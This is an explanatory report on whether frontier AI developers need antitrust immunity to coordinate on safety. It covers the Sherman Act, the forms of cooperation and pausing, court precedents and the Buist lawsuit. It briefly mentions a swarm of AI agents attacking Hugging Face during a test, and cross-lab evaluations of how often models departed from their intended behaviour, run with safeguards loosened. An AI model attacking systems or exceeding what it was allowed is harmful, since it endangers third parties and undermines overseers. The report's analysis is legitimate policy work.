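# Antitrust immunity for AI safety coordination under active state supervision

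## Why do AI developers ask for protection from antitrust law?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to increase the capabilities of AI models more slowly. He also asked the United States government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that rival companies could discuss safety with one another. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and courts treat an agreement to hold back a product as one of the most serious violations. The request made it more urgent to settle an older question about whether frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, should have immunity from antitrust law when they cooperate on safety. One answer is to grant immunity only while a government body reviews the companies' agreements and can veto them.

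Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then agreements with authoritarian governments. The antitrust problem arises at the second step, where companies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would have to permit these conversations but not join them, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026).

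Developers disagree about how much they need protection from antitrust law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the call to slow down but said the company could address safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic used to ask for less than it does now. In a 2024 submission to a federal agency, which the antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead quotes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the company asked only for guidance on what existing law allowed.

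### Why no developer wants to slow down alone

A developer that pauses alone puts its business at risk and does little for safety, because its rivals keep training and its customers, staff and investors can move to them. A less careful company may then end up with the most capable model in the world. Anthropic acknowledged this in June 2026, writing that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it wanted. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) treats this as a collective-action problem, in the sense that Amanda Askell and colleagues gave the term in a 2019 paper on AI development: all the companies would be better off if all cooperated, yet each believes it does better by defecting.

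As evidence, Felstead cites a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, asked all laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead's explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow. The episode is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that saw no point in pausing would not have paused even if it expected its rivals to. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

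In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement asking the US government to support work on the tools needed for a slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say that no company can credibly slow down alone. One of them, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, added that the signatories did not want a pause at that point but wanted to be able to have one later.

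How much legal protection the companies need depends on what kind of collective-action problem they face. Anthropic has said that it expects it would slow down if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. If every developer would do the same, the companies mainly need to talk and to check on one another. If some would rather keep advancing while the others slow down, the companies also need binding promises with penalties for breaking them, which are much harder to defend under antitrust law.

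Developers may also be asking out of self-interest, since a shared slowdown protects the companies that are already ahead. Amodei says one merit of coordinated pacing is that developers would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning building barriers against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article describes the exemption that AI companies sought from Congress and regulators as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

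Both explanations may well be true of the same company. An agreement that stops rivals from taking advantage of a company's caution also stops them from pushing one another to improve, and an outsider cannot tell from the request which effect the company values more. This uncertainty is a large part of the argument for having a public official examine the agreement itself.

Immunity would allow developers to cooperate but would not require them to, so a developer that prefers to compete could stay out. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wants no part in a joint slowdown.

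### What the developers might do together

"Safety cooperation" covers at least four activities, and they differ in how much freedom each company gives up.

The mildest form of coordination is sharing information about attacks on models, dangerous capabilities, accidents and near misses. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a voluntary arrangement to do this, though Felstead notes that few details of how it works are public.

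Companies can also test each other's models, since an outside team may catch failures that the developer's own staff no longer notice. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 with models they had already released. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the companies may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators. This is a guess, and ordinary commercial secrecy would also explain the choice.

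If all developers adopt common standards for evaluations and minimum safeguards, none can save money or time by doing less. But a standard also restricts what each developer may sell, and a demanding one can keep a smaller competitor out of the market.

The fourth activity is the coordinated pause, an agreement among rival developers to stop or delay training or releasing models under stated conditions. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett developed the best-known version in 2023, and Felstead describes its steps. Evaluators test a model for dangerous capabilities. If it fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate the capability, look for a remedy, and resume work once the model meets agreed safety thresholds. Amodei's limits on the rate of progress are milder, because training would continue at a slower pace.

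Through sharing and testing, companies learn from one another, but each remains free to decide what to do with that knowledge. A pause carries most of the legal risk because the companies jointly decide when products will become available.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

The main statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Its Section 1 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would outlaw most business contracts, so courts apply it only to restraints they consider unreasonable. A plaintiff therefore has to show that there was an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably.

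Section 1 applies only to agreements, so it doesn't cover purely independent decisions. A developer makes no agreement if it stops training because its own tests alarmed it, or if it sees a rival stop and independently decides to do the same. But an agreement need not be written or signed, and courts can infer one from what companies say to each other and then do. The difference between an independent decision and an agreement can be small. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first. Felstead points out that a promise merely to stop competing might count as one company's own decision. Assistance normally needs the other side's consent, and that consent creates an agreement.

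Once there is an agreement, courts judge it in one of two ways. Under the per se rule, they treat some agreements among competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without examining their effects or the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing each agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

The legality of a coordinated pause depends largely on which test a court applies. A pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors not to make or sell something for a time. Under the per se rule, the developers could not defend themselves by proving that the danger was real. The rule of reason would let them justify the pause, but only by its benefits to competition. They would have to argue, for instance, that customers will buy more AI services once they can trust them. An argument that competition itself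 had become too dangerous would probably fail.

Felstead also points out that a pause works only if the parties commit themselves, notify one another, verify compliance and punish defection. Each of these features helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A company can lower its legal risk by making the pause looser, but it then has less reason to believe that its rivals have stopped.

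### Who can sue, and what they can win

Four kinds of plaintiff can challenge an agreement among developers. The Justice Department can ask a court to stop it and can also bring criminal charges, although it normally reserves those for clear offences such as price fixing and bid rigging. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to end the conduct but cannot bring criminal charges. State attorneys general can seek injunctions and can claim damages on behalf of their residents. Private parties injured by the agreement can sue for an injunction and for three times their proven loss (treble damages), plus their lawyers' fees.

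Private plaintiffs worry companies most, because they can combine many small losses into one class action. AI subscribers have already brought such suits. The *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation complaint* (2025), filed by ChatGPT subscribers, alleges that an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI inflated the price they paid. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over the alleged slowdown on 18 September 2026, within days of Amodei's essay.

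As an illustration with invented figures, suppose several developers together have 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and the developers agree to delay their next models by three months. Subscribers pay $600 million over those months. Suppose also that a court finds the service was worth 10% less to them than it would have been without the delay.

- Proven loss: 10 million × $20 × 3 × 10% = $60 million
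- After trebling: $60 million × 3 = $180 million

Each defendant can be held liable for the whole $180 million, whatever its share of the market, and federal antitrust law gives it no right to make the others contribute. Suppose three of four defendants settle early for $10 million each. Courts subtract the settlements from the trebled damages, so the fourth faces a claim for $150 million. This puts heavy pressure on every defendant to settle, including one that thinks it would win.

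The 10% is the least certain figure in the calculation. Subscribers who say that a cartel raised a price can compare it with prices elsewhere or at other times, but those who complain of a delay have to prove what an unreleased model would have been worth to them, and the developers would contest every step. The sum at stake could be far smaller, or nothing. But a company's lawyers have to advise before anyone knows the outcome, and Felstead argues that the prospect of years of litigation deters cooperation even where the company would probably win.

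### Immunity and the weaker kinds of protection

People who call for "antitrust protection" can mean different things. Immunity, or an exemption, shields conduct from antitrust liability, whoever brings the case. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, for example, companies do not violate the antitrust laws by exchanging information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes.

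A safe harbour is a set of conditions that a company can meet to know in advance that it is protected from legal action, though the strength of that protection depends on who wrote it. A safe harbour in a statute binds the courts. The Justice Department and the FTC once published "safety zones" in their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, but these described only what the two agencies would ordinarily not challenge. The general zone covered collaborations whose participants together had no more than 20% of the market, so it would have been little use to a group of leading AI developers.

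Congress can also leave liability in place and reduce the damages. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act does this for qualifying joint research, which courts must judge under the rule of reason. Participants who notify the government can limit damages to actual losses, which in the example above would be $60 million instead of $180 million. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, and Felstead proposes amending it so it could cover pauses tied to specific safety triggers.

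Enforcement guidance is the weakest of these protections and the quickest to obtain. The agencies can explain how they read the law, or the Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. The agencies withdrew their collaboration guidelines in December 2024 and opened a joint inquiry on the subject on 23 February 2026. New guidelines would reassure companies about suits by the two agencies, but they would not stop a state attorney general or a class of subscribers from suing, and a later administration could withdraw them.

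Immunity is the only one of these options that rules out private treble-damages suits entirely, which is why developers considering a pause ask for it. It also leaves the public with the least recourse if the companies abuse it. Supervision is meant to fill that gap, and American law already has a model in state-action immunity, which the Supreme Court established in *Parker v. Brown* (1943). The Court later held that private companies qualify only if they are under "active supervision" by the state.

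In "active state supervision," "state" means one of the fifty US states, acting through its own legislature and officials, rather than government in general. An article in The Sling, a publication on competition policy, describes a typical case. New York has considered a council through which small nail salons would jointly set wages and working standards for their trade. Such coordination would ordinarily violate antitrust law, but the state legislature could shield it.

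Amodei addressed the request to the federal government, but only a state can confer immunity under the *Parker* doctrine. Even if a federal agency reviewed every term of a pause and monitored it daily, the companies would not gain that immunity. Their protection would have to come from Congress or some other rule of federal law. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, could at least try to invoke the doctrine, though the agreement's effects would reach far beyond its borders.

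## Which forms of safety cooperation does antitrust law already allow?

Most of the safety cooperation that developers have tried so far is probably legal. Felstead thinks that testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and jointly building models for safety research are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most such projects under the rule of reason. Legal risk grows as companies give up more of their freedom to decide what to sell and when to sell it. From the lowest risk to the highest, the main forms of cooperation are:

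| Form of cooperation | What the companies agree to do | Likely legal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Threat sharing | Exchange technical information about attacks and dangerous capabilities | Rule of reason; low risk if prices and release plans stay out of it |
| Joint evaluation | Test one another's models | Rule of reason; low risk for released models, higher for unreleased ones |
| Safety standards | Sell only models that meet a common requirement | Usually rule of reason, if neutral experts set the requirement |
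| Separate contracts with a common auditor | Stop work when the auditor reports a failure, including a rival's | Uncertain |
| Binding mutual pause | Stop work together under agreed conditions | Serious risk of per se illegality |

This order assumes that the companies take care. A sloppy exchange of information can be more dangerous than a well-run standard.

### Sharing threats and testing models

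The Frontier Model Forum runs the main scheme for sharing information about threats. All its member firms have signed an information-sharing agreement (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, 2025). They can warn one another about flaws in models, attackers and their methods, and "capabilities of concern". *FMF Information Sharing* lists examples of these capabilities, including help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and a model's ability to act autonomously.

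Learning about a new attack helps a company protect its model but does little to help it coordinate prices or launches with rivals. The legal danger comes from the other information companies share. Felstead warns that exchanging release dates or pricing plans can weaken competition even without a formal agreement. In AI, safety information is hard to separate from commercial information. If a developer warns that its unreleased model can find software flaws by itself, rivals also learn how far the developer has progressed.

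Excluding other companies from a safety collaboration can also create antitrust risk. In 2026 Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Madhavi Singh, writing on the competition-policy site ProMarket, argues that this consortium, Project Glasswing, could look like a joint refusal to deal with outsiders, which courts sometimes condemn per se. Google could secure its browser before smaller rivals could secure theirs. Singh does not say that anyone has brought such a claim. A group that published its membership criteria would be easier to defend.

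Joint evaluation carries slightly more risk because the companies see more of each other's products. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal tests on the other's released models. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, OpenAI tested two of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, and Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's, including GPT-4o and o3. The tests examined how often the models departed from their intended behaviour, and both companies loosened the safeguards that normally surround their models.

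Felstead thinks the National Cooperative Research and Production Act would probably cover companies that design such tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. But the Act guarantees review under the rule of reason only to those making or performing a contract, so informal cooperation between two research teams may not qualify.

Testing a rival's unreleased model is a harder case under antitrust law, because a tester who spends a week with the model learns roughly what it can do and may be able to guess when it will go on sale. The companies could reduce this risk by hiring an outside evaluator or by keeping their testers away from the staff who plan products.

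### Setting common standards

A standard restricts companies more than a test does, because it rules out products that fall short. The Supreme Court considered the dangers of setting standards in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), a case about the tubing that carries electrical wires through buildings. A private fire-safety association published an electrical code that many state and local governments adopted as law. The code allowed steel tubing, and nearly all tubing was steel. In 1980 a manufacturer asked the association to approve plastic tubing. The largest steel-tubing maker and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Group leaders directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

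The steel companies had a safety argument, since scientists had some reason to worry that burning plastic tubing would give off toxic fumes in high-rise buildings. The jury found that the steel maker had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe, but still held the company liable and awarded $3.8 million before trebling. The Supreme Court decided only that the steel maker could not claim the immunity that protects people who lobby the government. It did not review the finding that the company had broken the Sherman Act.

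The Court said private standards deserve scrutiny because agreeing on one is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". But it also said a safety standard can help competition if it rests on objective expert judgement and if procedures prevent members with a commercial interest from biasing it. Most lower courts had applied the rule of reason to private standards because of these possible benefits.

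AI developers would struggle to meet the neutrality requirement, because many of the people who know how to test the newest models work for the companies that sell them. If the leading developers adopted a threshold that a cheaper competitor could not meet, the competitor would compare them to the steel makers, and sincere concern about safety would not be a sufficient defence. The developers would be in a stronger legal position if outside experts held most of the votes and published their reasons.

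### Four ways to organise a pause

Alaga and Schuett proposed four versions of their scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each. In all four, developers respond to a failed test by pausing work and holding back related research. The versions differ in what makes a developer stop.

Under voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing and respond only to public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk here because there is no agreement, and courts have refused to treat rivals as conspirators merely because each considers what the others do. OpenAI acted alone in August 2026 when it slowed the release of its Astra model over potentially critical cybersecurity risks (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Around the same time, Anthropic said that its own most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place. OpenAI's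 decision was legally safe because it did not bind Anthropic, but for the same reason it could not slow the industry.

A pausing agreement carries the most antitrust risk. The developers bind themselves by contract to carry out the whole scheme, and a third party runs the tests. Felstead thinks a court might well see this as a straightforward agreement among competitors to limit output and condemn it as per se illegal.

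In the mutual-auditor version, each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports that its own model or another developer's has failed. Felstead finds this easier to defend, because an independent auditor who applies fixed tests leaves the developers less room to use the scheme for commercial ends. That could support an argument for the rule of reason.

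Separate contracts do not remove the problem. One company's failure would still stop another company's work, and few developers would sign unless they knew their rivals were signing too. Antitrust lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, and a court that finds one can treat the separate contracts as parts of a single agreement among the competitors. Most of the difficulty comes from the promise to stop when a rival fails. If each developer promised only to stop work on its own failing model, the contracts would look more like ordinary product certification, but they would do less for safety because other developers could keep working on similar models.

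The remaining version, pausing requirements, replaces the contracts with a law or regulation. Companies that pause because the law requires it are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem largely disappears. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

If developers do rely on a contract, the features that make the pause work would also give a plaintiff evidence. The notices would show when each company learned of a rival's failed test and stopped work in response. Inspections of computing centres or training records would suggest that each company stopped on condition that the others did.

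Enforcing an agreement among competitors can look especially bad in court. *NCAA v. Board of Regents of Univ. of Okla.* (1984) concerned limits on televised football set by the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs American college sport. The Supreme Court recounted that in 1951 the University of Pennsylvania announced it would televise all its home games despite the limits. The association declared Pennsylvania a member in bad standing, the four colleges due to play there that year refused to come, and the university backed down. The designers of an AI pause would want rivals to respond to a defector with similar resolve, but a plaintiff's lawyer would describe that response as a cartel disciplining one of its members.

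### Would a court accept safety as a defence?

The developers would first try to avoid the per se rule, and the college football case is their best precedent. The association's plan capped the number of games on television, an output limit that courts would ordinarily condemn per se. The Court applied the rule of reason instead, because teams cannot play football unless they agree on some rules. It added that colleges need a common rule against paying players, because a college that adopted one alone might soon stop winning games.

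Developers could make the same argument about safety, since a company that holds back alone also falls behind its competitors. But the Court accepted the colleges' restrictions because they gave the public a kind of football that might not otherwise exist. An AI pause withholds a product, and companies have sold AI models for years without joint limits. To use the precedent, developers would have to persuade a judge that customers cannot get trustworthy advanced models unless the companies slow down together.

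Felstead suggests that judges might also avoid the per se rule because they have little experience with agreements like this one. The opinion offers limited support for that, because the Court said its decision did not rest on inexperience and noted that limits on price and output are generally suspicious enough to condemn without studying an industry's special features.

Even if the developers won this argument, they could still lose the case, as the colleges did. The Court found that the television plan raised prices and reduced the number of games viewers could watch. It accepted that the association deserved some respect as the guardian of a tradition, but said "good motives will not validate an otherwise anticompetitive practice".

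Under the rule of reason, the developers would have to justify the pause, and the obvious reason to give is danger to the public. The Supreme Court rejected a defence of this kind in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to compete on price, so a client had to choose an engineer by reputation and could discuss the fee only afterwards. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap, inferior work that endangered the public. It also said it had never enforced the ban, but the trial court found that members had policed it by contacting one another and prospective clients.

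The trial court never investigated whether price competition had made buildings less safe, and the Supreme Court held that it did not need to. The Court called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". By passing the Act, Congress had decided that competition generally produces better goods and services, so judges could not reopen the question for engineering. The justices counted safety among the qualities that competition improves.

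The justices also worried that an exception for dangerous products would come close to repealing the Act, because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if companies make them badly. They said an industry with special problems should ask Congress for an exemption, as farm cooperatives and insurers had done.

Only five of the eight justices who took part joined this section of the opinion. Two others agreed with the result but thought the opinion's implications for ethical rules went too far. The principle has still lasted, and six years later, in the college football case, a seven-justice majority repeated that a defendant cannot rely on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable.

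The engineers' case leaves some room for caution. An engineer acting alone may refuse to quote a price before understanding the job, and by the same logic a developer acting alone may hold back a model. The Court also noted that judges had upheld some marketing restrictions where the seller mainly wanted to protect the public from harm or itself from liability, and competition did not suffer. A developer might use that reasoning to defend selling a model with advanced biological skills only to approved laboratories. It would be much harder to apply it to an agreement among rivals not to build the model.

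### Does catastrophic harm change the answer?

The developers' best reply is that competition does not reliably protect people who aren't customers. Customers who might be hurt by a product have a reason to pay for a safer one, which gives companies a reason to supply it. But if somebody uses an AI model to create a pathogen, most of the victims will never have bought access to it. No customer is paying for their safety, so a company that spends heavily on protecting them may lose business to one that does not. Felstead points out that the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction, and suggests that a court might therefore be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by failed evaluations.

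This is a good economic argument, but the engineers could have made much the same one. The people who die when a bridge collapses are seldom the engineer's clients, and the Court expressly considered harm to "the public at large". AI differs because the harm could be on a larger scale and might be irreversible. The justices did not discuss a danger of that size in 1978, so a later judge could distinguish their decision.

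The argument would probably help the developers most in getting a full hearing under the rule of reason, or in persuading the Justice Department not to sue, though a private plaintiff would have no reason to show the same restraint. It is less likely to win the case outright, because a judge would still have to explain why a court, rather than Congress, should decide that an industry ought to stop competing. The developers could make the same argument to Congress, where that objection would not apply.

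### What happened when carmakers cooperated on smog?

Air pollution also harms people who did not buy the product, and in the 1960s the federal government encouraged carmakers to work together to reduce it. In 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for allegedly using that cooperation to hold back pollution controls. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* describes the charges. One concerned a device that fed unburned petrol from the crankcase back into the engine and cost the buyer $5 to $10. The department said the companies could have fitted it a year earlier but had agreed to wait.

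The department also accused car executives of lying when they said it was technologically impossible to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models. According to the complaint, the carmakers installed the controls only after companies outside the industry had developed similar devices. The department also alleged that the carmakers had used a patent-sharing agreement to limit what they would pay outsiders for pollution-control inventions.

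The government never proved any of this. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months and returned no indictment, as the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California recorded in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The companies denied wrongdoing and settled the civil case after eight months of negotiation, refusing any clause that admitted liability. States, counties and cities tried to block the settlement because they wanted a judgment they could use to claim treble damages, but the court rejected their attempt. In later private suits, reported as *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay.

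The settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to a summary of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.* (1981). These terms indicate that the government feared carmakers would have no need to hurry if each knew that no rival would fit a better device first. It also seems to have feared that if all the carmakers called a standard impossible, regulators would have nobody in the industry to dispute the claim.

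An AI pause would differ because it would delay the dangerous product rather than the device that makes it safer. But the same meetings could produce either kind of delay. Developers might agree that nobody should introduce an expensive safeguard until everyone was ready, and present the agreement as a common safety standard. Officials who merely encouraged them to cooperate would have no way of noticing. In the smog case, the Justice Department could at least investigate and sue. If the carmakers had been immune, the public would have depended on a supervisor to discover the delay.

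### How much cooperation has legal doubt prevented?

Chrysler warned that the smog suit would inhibit joint work on pollution. AI companies and their supporters now make a similar complaint about antitrust law in general, but the evidence that cooperation has gone ahead is stronger than the evidence that lawyers have stopped it.

The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after the Forum had spent about a year working with their experts and lawyers on what they could share. The Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reports that it has since set up the scheme. The year of preparation is a documented delay, but it is unclear how much of it antitrust law caused, since the companies would also have wanted legal advice about trade secrets and about handling information that could help an attacker. Anthropic's Project Glasswing also went ahead, with its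 competitor Google among the participants.

Companies have also cooperated against distillation attacks, which copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese actors from replicating their technology. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to say whether this was lawful, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He said the division monitors the AI industry for unlawful collaboration but is open to "creative solutions". His answer leaves the legal risk unresolved, but the companies had already started cooperating.

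In this case the companies had a strong commercial reason to accept some legal risk, because distillation threatens their revenue. They have less reason to accept it for safety work that costs money and mainly protects outsiders. Legal doubt could therefore deter the cooperation the public needs most, even while companies continue projects that pay for themselves. This is plausible, but the distillation case cannot confirm it.

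The 2025 joint evaluation does not show that antitrust law limited cooperation either. Felstead's 2025 paper described the evaluation's restriction to released models as a possible shortfall but did not attribute it to antitrust law. The suggestion that the companies feared regulators came later. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro because the model did not work with the interface Anthropic's testing tools used.

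Most of the remaining evidence is people saying that the law is a deterrent. In its 2024 submission, Anthropic wrote that clearer rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank, asked the antitrust agencies for safe harbours covering AI safety and cybersecurity. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. These statements come from a company with an interest in the outcome and from advocates of policy change. Altman, by contrast, believes OpenAI can address safety without an exemption. Better evidence would be a specific project that a developer dropped on its lawyers' advice, but companies have little reason to publish such advice.

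There is reason to think antitrust law deters companies from joining a binding pause, even without anyone's testimony that it does. The precedents are unfavourable, the damages could be large, and Felstead concludes that Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against signing. The law is much more permissive about threat sharing and joint tests, and companies have already gone ahead with both, so any deterrence probably limits how much they share.

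Those lawyers also have to consider European Union competition law, which can reach foreign companies with customers in the EU and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. An exemption from American antitrust law would not protect a developer from these fines. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined fourteen forms of AI cooperation under EU law and concluded that careful design should avoid serious problems, but that uncertainty alone could dissuade companies from taking part.

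## Have public calls for a slowdown already created antitrust liability?

The public calls for a slowdown in September 2026 led to a lawsuit within a week, but no court has found any company liable. The central question in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* is whether the heads of rival companies made an agreement when they endorsed the same essay. The plaintiffs have a fair chance of persuading a judge to let the case proceed, mainly because some of the companies had also been talking in private. They will find it much harder to prove that they lost money.

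### The claim and where it stands

Four paid subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September in the federal district court for Northern California. They want to represent a nationwide class of other paid subscribers, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California.

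The plaintiffs allege a horizontal agreement, meaning one between direct competitors, in which the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly. They say this violates Section 1 of the Sherman Act and makes the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. Stan reports that they want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. They do not allege that the companies invented their safety concerns, and they hardly need to, because the Supreme Court's decisions in *National Society of Professional Engineers* and *NCAA v. Board of Regents* leave little room for good motives as a defence.

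By early December 2026, the press had reported no motion to dismiss and no ruling. Defendants in such cases usually begin with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to decide whether the facts alleged in the complaint, if true, would be a violation.

### A case built from public statements

As Stan points out, all the *Buist* plaintiffs' facts come from press reports or named executives' public statements. They have no leaked emails or confession from a participant, which plaintiffs in conspiracy cases often rely on. The plaintiffs present the public record as a strength, writing that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

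The alleged proposal is Amodei's essay of 12 September. The alleged acceptance came the same day, when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

*Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also allege the coordination began to take shape months earlier. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem*, a commentary written by ChatGPT-5.6 and published by Hetzscholdt (2026), dates an alleged working group to July. It also cites a WIRED report that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown could violate antitrust law.

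Two remarks about an antitrust waiver are central to the complaint. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's remark as proof that they intended to go ahead without a waiver. They add that no waiver exists, Congress has passed no exemption, and no agency has ordered a slowdown.

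The inference from Amodei's remark is weak. Someone who asks for permission may well be planning to wait for it, and Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination "will require government support". The remark is also little evidence of what Google or SpaceXAI believed.

Altman's remark is more damaging, but it is unclear what OpenAI meant to go ahead with. In a longer excerpt of the post quoted in *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), Altman welcomed a federal framework of consistent safety requirements, then said OpenAI could "begin the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption or a law. Altman also said that OpenAI already writes its own safety case (a documented argument that the risks are under control) before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly. That would be an independent decision. But Altman also said that shared industry standards would lead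 to better outcomes, and OpenAI cannot create those by itself.

### Do matching statements show an agreement?

Subscribers also brought the leading precedent, *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007). They alleged that the regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories, and their main evidence was that the companies had stayed out. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because each company had its own reasons to stay out. A complaint must contain enough facts to suggest that the companies actually agreed. Rivals may lawfully watch one another and act alike as long as each decides for itself, a practice lawyers call conscious parallelism.

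The *Twombly* plaintiffs also cited a public statement. The head of the phone company Qwest had said that competing in a neighbour's territory "might be a good way to turn a quick dollar" but that this didn't make it right. The Court noted that the complaint quoted only part of his remarks, and that a judge could read the rest of the press coverage, in which he also called the business model unsustainable.

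The AI companies can use the same rule. A judge who reads Amodei's whole essay will see that he says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, which was to admit outside evaluators, and Amodei described shared limits on progress as still to be arranged.

*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) is a better precedent for the plaintiffs. The manager of two affiliated Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors the same letter, asking them to stop cheaper cinemas from showing certain films for less than 25 cents or in double bills. The letter named all eight recipients, so each knew its rivals had received the same request. The government had no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed it with one another, but the Court still found a conspiracy because the distributors had known of the plan and taken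 part in it.

An essay that three rivals endorse within a day somewhat resembles that letter. But the distributors went on to impose the restrictions, whereas an executive can praise a proposal without promising to carry it out. Constantin reported that Altman made one definite promise on 12 September, to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, but admitting evaluators does not in itself delay a product.

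Courts are more willing to infer an agreement when a company does something that would make little sense unless its rivals were doing it too. If a developer now slows down, plaintiffs can quote the industry's own warnings against slowing down alone to argue that the developer must have had assurances from its rivals.

Lehane's statement is probably the most useful fact in the complaint because it describes direct contact between competitors. He did not say whether the companies discussed only test methods and security incidents or also how fast to train new models, which would be much riskier. He also did not name SpaceXAI, so the case against that company depends more on Musk's public endorsement.

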